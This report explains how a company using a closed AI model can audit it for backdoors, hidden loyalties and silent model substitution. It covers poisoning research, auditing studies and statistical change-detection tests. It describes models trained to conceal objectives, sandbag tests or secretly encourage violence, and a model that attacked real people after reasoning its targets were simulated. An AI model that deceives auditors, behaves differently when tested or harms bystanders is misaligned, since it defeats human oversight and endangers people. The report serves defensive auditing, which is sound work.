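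An outside poisoner is more limited than a dishonest provider in the trigger rules they can plant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model can learn the trigger rule only from which training examples are paired with the bad response. A defender with as many examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the model had could run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. Posting signed messages on forums would therefore not teach a model to check signatures.

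Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the reconstruction worked when the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, but they did no better than chance when it depended on a random key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This helps a provider more than a vendor. The defender in Kaneko's proof has the weights and many inputs that set off the backdoor, which might become available after an incident. The proof covers working out the rule from those inputs, but not discovering that a backdoor exists. A provider whose data was poisoned by someone else also has good reason to investigate, and it can search that data for the source and retrain the model. A malicious provider would control the evidence and not want to release it. The vendor can't tell these two providers apart, and Zingg and colleagues point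 out that even finding a backdoor wouldn't prove the developer's guilt, because someone else could have poisoned the data.

### Training data that looks harmless

Providers screen their training data, but a model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats and had it continue number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues used the same kind of data for their German-speaking backdoor.

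*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the weights. Because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works, the paper investigates this explanation on open-weight models instead.

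Subliminal learning usually fails when the two models come from different families, which would make it of little use to an outside attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this limit. A model told to favour the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer in which they detected the preference. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the effect, including a model told what to look for and another that reworded every answer. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the preference, but did worse when it appeared only after a password.

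The training sets in most of these experiments were entirely poisoned, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell. But the share hardly mattered for Souly and colleagues' triggers, and adding clean data made the backdoor stronger in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. A provider therefore can't settle on one safe level of contamination for all attacks.

Traits can also spread without an attacker. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced some odd behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date, largely to the older model that wrote its training examples. Dropping certain examples didn't remove the behaviour, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. Providers often train models on other models' output, so a flaw can pass from one generation to the next even though each example looks fine.

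*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested screening at Anthropic against a deliberate attacker. The researchers had Claude write examples meant to misalign a small research model without setting off a monitor that resembled Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Anthropic uses other defences besides screening, and Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outsider normally can't do but an insider might be able to.

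### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can clean some models of backdoors without first checking for them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs.

Suppose a user wants 37 + 58 but suspects that someone has tampered with the program's answer to that exact sum. The user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program compute 37 + 20 = 57 and 58 − 20 = 38, then 57 + 38 = 95. The program never receives 37 + 58. Each step might go wrong by chance, but more than half of attempts succeed, so the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer. The full version uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes the disguised numbers completely random.

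The same approach works on a model if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. If they lie close to a straight line, the user can pick two random points on a line through the real input, query the model at those points, and extend the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer for the real input. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove versions for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All these methods need only black-box access, so a vendor could use them on a closed model.

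The support assistant's refund decisions have no known structure of this kind, so the vendor can't replace a complaint about a kettle with random emails whose correct answers determine the answer to the complaint. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real-world models.

In randomised smoothing, a user averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. The nearest substitute for text would be to have another model reword each email several times and then follow the majority decision across the versions. Rewording could destroy a trigger that depends on five exact tokens, but some known triggers consist of a writing style or a sentence pattern, which could survive it. Smoothing fails against a deliberate backdoor if the attacker has corrupted the answers to all the nearby inputs too. The vendor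 would also pay for several model calls per email.

### Why a provider might not plant one

The strongest reassurance is that a proven backdoor could damage the provider's business. A large provider sells the same model to thousands of companies and could lose many of them, far more than it would gain by tricking one shop into giving refunds. This is a good reason to think that a major provider's management hasn't ordered a backdoor for petty fraud. The argument is weaker if the order comes from a government or if an employee acts alone, and it doesn't apply to an outsider who poisons the training data. A guilty provider also has less to fear from exposure because it is hard to prove who planted a backdoor.

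Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments, so the experiments show what attackers could do, not how often they do it. A lack of publicly known cases would be weak reassurance, because a well-made backdoor causes no trouble until someone uses it, and even then the result may look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the vendor thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor, and that a backdoor would stay undiscovered 90% of the time. If the vendor hears of no discovery, it should lower its estimate only to about 0.9%. Running 10,000 tests of its own and finding nothing wrong would lower the estimate even less if the trigger is a phrase that ordinary customers never write.

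## How much an audit through the API can find

The proofs about undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who is expert in cryptography. Most of the faults the support assistant could have are less well hidden. It might grant refunds too easily, give worse service to customers who write poor English, or promote one brand of kettle over others. The vendor can look for such faults only by sending text through the API and reading the output, and auditors disagree about how much this can show.

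### Two views of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms from their inputs and outputs, answered each reason in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe.

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that there are far too many possible inputs for an auditor to cover. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and such guesses often miss jailbreaks and backdoors. O'Neil replies that she collects all the historical data she can get, rather than guessing, and looks at how the system treated actual people. For the support assistant, this would mean checking past refund decisions instead of inventing emails.

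An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as the model without the provider's filter. O'Neil agrees but doesn't see this as a flaw. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out where.

Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to that test without fixing anything else. O'Neil, however, says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

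O'Neil disagrees least with Casper and colleagues about explanations and repairs. They note that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached them, and that a finding from a black-box audit gives developers little to work with except more training on the failed cases. O'Neil accepts both points. She thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest.

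Much of this dispute arises because the two sides want to audit different things. O'Neil mentions the health company Optum, whose algorithm treated Black patients badly. A system like that makes one kind of decision about a known group of people, and its decisions are on record. Casper and colleagues want to know the worst a general-purpose model could do, including with inputs nobody has sent yet.

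The vendor can find out from outputs alone whether the assistant refuses more refunds to customers who write poor English, but it can't learn that way whether some email would make the assistant refund a stranger's order, because an archive contains only emails people have already sent.

White-box access can sometimes give evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers that look untailored, but an auditor with access to the model's activations can train a detector to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no such detector works, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them.

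*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives auditors concrete evidence about the particular system, and they can use it before the system has harmed anyone. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the system behaves the same way in a test as in use.

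### What auditors found with more access

Researchers can test these claims by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated grading of its answers, and to conceal this objective when asked about it. Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed despite extensive efforts.

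This result seems to support Casper and colleagues, but it can't show whether access to the weights made the difference, because only one team worked through the API and that team also lacked the training data. The United Nations University (UNU) also describes a clue that required neither the weights nor the training data. The model was more likely to reveal its objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it answered as the assistant.

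In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors with access to activations still failed to tell which models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones of sandbagging.

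A detector that read activations flagged one of the sandbagging models, but it also raised false alarms, so the auditors found it hard to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A vendor could try the same thing through a fine-tuning API, if its provider still offers one.

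This experiment had only one team of auditors, so it can't give reliable detection rates. But it suggests that the result depends on how hard someone tried to hide the behaviour. In a practice round, where the opposing team made only a token effort, black-box methods mostly worked.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

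An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its system prompt | 35.5% | Ordinary API |
| Also have the model continue raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% | Control over the text format |
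| Also have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% | Control over the text format |
| Also write the start of the model's answer and let it continue (prefilling) | 51.6% | Prefilling |
| Also push the activations toward honest answers | 22.3% | White-box |

The three best tools count as black-box tools because they need neither the weights nor the activations. They worked this well only when a second model wrote many varied inputs for them and the agent received all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion but left the agent to write the inputs, the agent never used it.

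Prefilling works because a model tends to continue consistently with the text it already has. If an answer begins with "The thing I was trained not to mention is", a refusal no longer fits. Raw text and user messages help because the models were trained to conceal the behaviour when answering as an assistant, and that training carries over less well to other kinds of text.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations, and they made the results slightly worse with the stronger training against confessing. Pushing models toward honesty hurt the results because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed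 false leads.

For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, it saw some related to regulation, asked about them and succeeded in eight runs. But text completion and prefilling with varied inputs each led to success in 15 runs.

These results count against the general claim that auditors need white-box access. The investigator agent was fairly weak, though, and a better one might learn more from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had the relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

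The result for plain chat matters most to the vendor. The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, but often missed ones that depend on the situation. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

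### A loyalty with a narrow trigger

A behaviour that appears in only a few situations is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to secretly serve one politician. The models behaved like normal assistants unless a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help the politician. In about 70% of those conversations, they encouraged violence or sabotage, compared with at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

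Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, with prompts that assumed different levels of knowledge about the loyalty. They detected nothing when the prompts assumed an auditor knew only that a model can have secret loyalties, or knew what kind of user triggered this one. When the prompts named the politician, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

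Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so even with no detections, the true rate could be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike its training examples, even when the auditor knew everything about it. That unreliability makes the loyalty harder to detect but also less useful to whoever planted it.

Auditors who don't know whom a model favours can test a list of candidates and compare the results. Lamerton and Roger got the loyal behaviour in 18% of responses when their prompts named the politician the model favoured, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. But those prompts also described the right kind of user. Testing 1,000 candidates in 1,000 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20 million conversations. The support assistant is easier to check because it can do only a few things for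 a few companies. The vendor would need 12,000 conversations to test 60 brands and couriers in ten situations.

Access to the training data helped much more. In one test, 12.5% of the training examples were poisoned. Lamerton and Roger had a small model rate 100 random examples for suspicious content, and five of the seven that got the highest score were poisoned. An attacker might disguise the examples better, but a vendor using a closed model can't run even this simple check.

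### What commercial APIs withhold

AuditBench's best tools require control over the exact text the model continues. Anyone running an open-weight model has this control, because their own software adds the markers that separate a user's message from the answer. With a closed model, the provider's software adds them. The vendor can ask a closed model to write what a customer might say next, but the model then replies as the assistant, the role in which it has learned to conceal things.

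Anthropic ended prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to the *Claude Platform* release notes. Since Opus 4.7, released that April, the API has also returned an error if a customer changes the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

The best known of these settings is temperature. At temperature T, the software raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose that at one point in its output the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a wrongful refund request instead of a refusal, which is odds of 1 to 999. A temperature of 2 changes the odds to their square root, about 1 to 32. If the API allowed that temperature, a tester could expect to see the failure about once in 33 attempts instead of once in 1,000.

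Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists further restrictions on the company's newest models. Customers can't turn off the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The API encrypts this reasoning, though customers can ask for a summary. Customers also can't force the model to call a particular tool, so a tester can't make the support assistant call the refund tool just to see what amount it would fill in.

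OpenAI has set similar limits since it introduced reasoning models in 2024. It shows customers at most a summary of the reasoning, and its reasoning models have generally not returned token probabilities while they reason. Those probabilities would help a vendor measure rare failures and notice when the provider has changed the model.

Providers say they hide their models' reasoning mainly to prevent copying. A competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's reasoning, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some customers got Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it. The API now rejects a request that includes earlier reasoning if the customer has changed the messages before it. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, it named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning.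 It also wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's release notes give no reason for removing prefilling or fixing the sampling settings. Preventing jailbreaks may be part of the reason, since a user who can write the start of a harmful answer is more likely to get the model to complete it.

These are serious concerns, but the restrictions also affect honest testers, because an auditor's request can look like one from someone trying to copy the model. For example, to find out what caused a bad refund, the vendor might want to delete one sentence from a customer's email and keep everything that followed. With Claude Fable 5.2, the vendor has to drop the earlier reasoning or run the whole exchange again, and a new run may go differently for reasons unrelated to the deleted sentence.

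Anthropic's API now labels some refusals with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", which helps a tester recognise when a safety filter has blocked a request. Customers can also have the API pass refused requests to an older model automatically. A vendor should leave this off during tests, or some answers will come from the older model instead of the one being tested.

An auditor of a current Claude model can't use prefilling or raw text, and so has roughly the access that produced the 35.5% result in AuditBench. Some providers give selected outsiders more access, but a vendor can't assume it will be one of them.

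### When the model suspects a test

An auditor's tests can give misleading results if the model recognises them as tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Claude Fable 5.2, which ordinary customers can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

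A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic tried to measure this by having an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5 received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. But cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

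A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

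If a vendor's assistant pays a fraudulent refund in a test, the vendor should count it as a failure, even if the model's reasoning shows that it suspected a test. If the assistant refuses, the vendor learns less, since that suspicion may be the only reason it refused.

Auditing real records, as O'Neil prefers, can help catch a model that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the excess emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road, without access to the software. The support assistant's vendor can similarly check what the assistant does with real customers.

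The vendor can make its tests hard for the model to recognise, which is easier with refund emails than with the dramatic scenarios of many safety tests. The test emails should be adapted from real ones, with the customers' names replaced by other plausible names, and the system prompt and tools should be identical to those in the live product. The vendor can block the payment in its own code after the model requests the refund. Only the test email itself could then reveal to the model that it is being tested.

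### A test plan for the support assistant

The vendor can run all of the following tests with ordinary API access and its own software.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay 3,000 old emails for which staff have confirmed the right decision | How often the assistant errs on ordinary mail | How it handles emails unlike those in the archive |
| Send versions of an email that differ only in a name, brand or language | Whether the assistant treats the versions differently | Favouritism toward a name not on the list, or in a situation not covered |
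| Have an attacking model write injections and revise them after each failure | That an attack works, and how many attempts it took | That no attack works, since a stronger attacker might succeed |
| Have an investigating agent chat with the assistant and look for odd habits | Habits that appear in many ordinary conversations | Habits with a rare trigger, or ones that the model conceals well |
| Send forbidden tool requests straight to the vendor's code, without using the model | Whether the code blocks those requests | Whether the model makes good decisions within the limits |
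| Review a random sample of live decisions every week | How the assistant behaves with real customers | Rare failures, and any failure in time to prevent it |

The vendor should test the forbidden tool requests first, because this takes little work and gives the most conclusive results. It can have its code process a $400 refund request, a request for another customer's order, and 300 requests for $50 each in one day. If the code blocks everything it should, those limits hold whatever the model outputs.

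Comparing versions of an email takes more messages than people tend to expect. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of refunds for one brand and 6% for another. The vendor needs roughly 400 emails per brand to have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If it compares 60 brands at the usual 5% significance level, about three will look different by chance, so it should retest those with new emails before drawing conclusions.

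For the injection test, the vendor should use the strongest attacking model it can afford and let it practise against the real filters. The vendor can also use a white-box method, calculating attacks from an open model's weights and then trying them on the closed model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. Injections made this way often look like gibberish, which a person or an attacking model writing ordinary sentences would be unlikely to try.

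The vendor should give the investigating agent a smaller budget, because AuditBench suggests it will find obvious habits fairly quickly but miss most of the well-hidden ones. The vendor should tell it to concentrate on what the assistant could do for someone's benefit, such as recommending a product, waiving a return fee or giving a discount.

The weekly review has to include refusals and ordinary replies as well as refunds, because a customer the assistant wrongly turned away may never complain. If staff check 200 random decisions a week and find no errors, the vendor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%. After ten weeks without errors, that limit falls to 0.15%, provided the same model answered throughout.

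## How a vendor can check which model it is being served

The vendor of the support assistant requests a model by name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. The vendor may therefore want to check whether it is getting the advertised model, whether that model has changed since last week, and whether the provider is running it correctly.

Whether a model has changed, whether it is the right model, and whether it is running correctly are separate questions. Comparing a model's outputs with last week's won't reveal that a reseller has served a cheaper substitute since the first day. A faulty server can also give bad answers while running the right weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between swapping one model for another and a change within an endpoint (an address at which a company serves a model) that the provider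 considers unchanged.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can check the file by comparing its hash with the published one. The vendor of the support assistant has no file to hash. It can't check for exactly matching replies either, because the provider's software normally picks tokens at random. Replies can differ even without the randomness. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned it off for 100 questions and found that the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same open-weight models, because differences in chips and software were enough to change the text.

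### Comparing two batches of replies

Single replies vary, so the vendor has to compare distributions of replies. Let P be the distribution the vendor expects for a set of prompts, and Q the distribution the API produces now. The vendor tests the hypothesis that P = Q. A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the chance that it detects a given change.

Suppose the vendor keeps one borderline email, in which a customer writes that a kettle "stopped working after a while". On launch day it sends the email 100 times with the same system prompt, tools and settings. The model requests a refund 30 times and asks the customer a question 70 times. This week the counts are 50 and 50. The squared distance between the two sets of proportions is

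(0.3 − 0.5)² + (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.08

*AgentProv* (2026) applies this measure to a model's choice of tools over many prompts. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.08, the vendor pools the 200 replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new batches of 100 and recomputes the distance. Over thousands of shuffles, only about 0.6% give a distance that large or larger, so the model's behaviour has probably changed.

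A batch of 100 requests costs about 57 cents if each request uses 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, at $3 and $12 per million. A vendor that tests daily and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.01 should expect three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before complaining to the provider.

Smaller changes take much larger batches to detect. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the vendor needs about 90 replies per batch for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 30% to 50%, and about 1,400 for a shift from 30% to 35%. Testing with one email also checks only one decision.

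### Tests that need a reference copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extends this approach to whole texts. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then adds the average similarity within one batch to the average within the other, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. In the refund example, two launch-day decisions agree 58% of the time, two of this week's agree 50% of the time, and a launch-day decision agrees with one of this week's 50% of the time. That gives 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, as before.

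The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or quantized, using 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a 5% false-alarm rate. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the companies disclosed any optimisation that would change the output.

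*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API reply per prompt. The auditor also generates, say, 100 replies to the same prompt on a trusted local copy of the model. The local copy scores all 101 replies by how highly it ranked each of their tokens among the possible next tokens. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking by score. If the API's replies bunch toward one end over many prompts, the models differ. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test. The test had more statistical power than Gao and colleagues' test in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried.

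Both audits relied on having the published weights. With a closed model, the vendor has no independent reference copy.

### What a closed model can be compared with

A vendor that buys a closed model through a reseller or a cloud company can compare the model's replies with those from the provider's own API. A vendor that buys from the provider directly can compare them only with its own past records. If the provider had served a cheaper model than the one it advertised from the start, today's replies would still match those records. Published benchmark scores give a rough check, but outsiders usually obtained them through the same API.

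Past records are more useful for detecting change, and the cheapest method uses token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers repeat the request and average the logarithm of each token's probability. They then compare the averages with earlier ones using a permutation test, which checks whether the difference is larger than randomly shuffling the old and new results would usually produce. On small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

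The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieved nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so tiny rounding differences decide which of the two appears. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. Suppose 50 replies on launch day split evenly between two words, and ten replies today all contain the same word. If nothing had changed, the chance of that would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

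The table gives the cost of hourly tests on one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The score is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for tied prompts comes from a later experiment with more models, so small differences between it and the other scores mean little.

| Method | What it needs | Score on small changes | Cost per year |
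|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | Text at a temperature of zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of suspected changes, so outsiders can't tell how many were real or what caused them. The later project monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with tied prompts and found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them in its changelog, which recorded that it had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

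If a closed model's API doesn't return token probabilities or let the vendor set the temperature, the vendor can't use these cheap tests and has to compare ordinary replies instead, as in the refund example.

A very sensitive test also reacts to harmless changes, so an alarm from token-probability tracking doesn't show whether the provider has replaced the model or moved it to different chips. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) finds that a trained classifier's score is mostly unaffected by changes such as a different temperature or an added system prompt, so it tests which model is answering. A score based on token probabilities tests the exact configuration. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes substitution from harmless changes by how the replies differ. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the whole batch of replies, while occasional substitution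 adds a few that would be very unusual for the advertised model.

### What a pinned version name promises

Providers usually offer pinned versions, with a date or version number in the name to signal that the model will stay the same. They may switch an undated name to a newer version. Pinning can work well. For example, OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no detectable change in the tracking data between June and December 2025.

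But a pinned name identifies a version of the model, not everything that affects its answers. The provider can still change its chips, its filters, the software that picks each token, or the way it distributes requests among servers. An honest provider can also break one of these by accident, as Anthropic did in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened:

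- From August 5, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on August 29 it affected more, reaching 16% in the worst hour.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged there. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
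- Also on August 25, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which triggered a hidden bug in a compiler. The software sometimes dropped the likeliest token altogether.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's public status page, announced on September 12 that the company had identified the causes. The first fault had begun more than five weeks earlier.

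The faults were in Anthropic's servers and software, so pinning a version gave no protection. The vendor's own tests might also have missed them. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a batch of 100 test requests would contain fewer than one misrouted request on average. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. One customer could get many bad answers while another got none, so a vendor's test account might not have received the same service as its customers.

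Anthropic states that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't verify this from outside, because a deliberate cut in quality can produce the same replies as an accidental fault.

A product can also get worse while the API works as before. In spring 2026 users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. All three were in the software around the model. In the support assistant, the vendor is responsible for that software. The vendor should rerun its test emails with last month's system prompt and code before blaming the provider.

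### Resellers that serve something else

The risk of deliberate substitution is greater when a vendor buys access from an unofficial reseller, which it might do because the reseller charges less or serves a country that the provider doesn't. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which were used in 187 academic papers. They excluded cloud companies with documented arrangements, such as Microsoft's Azure, and services that disclose where they send requests. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

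They then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all, with a method that recognises models by their answers to a few special questions. Eleven endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised, and three more differed substantially from the official version. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. "Gemini 2.5 Flash" answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly at all three resellers, compared with 83.82% through Google's API.

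In a controlled trial, the recognition method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The corresponding rates for Gao and colleagues' test in the same trial were 4.67% and 18.67%. In two of the 11 failures, the answers looked like those of a larger, more expensive model from the same family, which a cheating reseller would have no reason to serve. Those two may be errors, but errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

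Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 resellers. Answers to factual questions differed from the official API's for at least one model at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the provider, and at two of the other ten. In a second round 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a warning, so one clean test is weak evidence that a reseller will pass again a month later.

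Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Wu and colleagues confirmed that one of them charged its customers for the extra tokens. The resellers may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. In the first round, four resellers also returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. A reseller can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, so it could insert a refund request that the model never made. The vendor's refund cap would still apply, but the reseller would already have the customers' emails.

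### How a dishonest seller can pass the tests

Cai and colleagues tested several ways a seller could save money without being detected. The simplest was to quantize the model. Classifiers trained to distinguish the full model's text from the quantized model's did no better than chance. Benchmarks barely helped either. The full version of one Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test, and the quantized version scored 77.84%.

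A seller can also use the substitute for only some requests, which makes the overall difference in replies smaller and harder to detect. When a quantized model wrote 20% of the replies, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. In the refund example, if a substitute requests a refund 50% of the time but handles only a fifth of the emails, the overall rate rises from 30% to 34%, and the vendor needs about 2,100 replies per batch instead of 90. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, a test on local models detected a full substitution every time after eight turns of a conversation, but only about 35% of the time when the substitute wrote a quarter of the turns.

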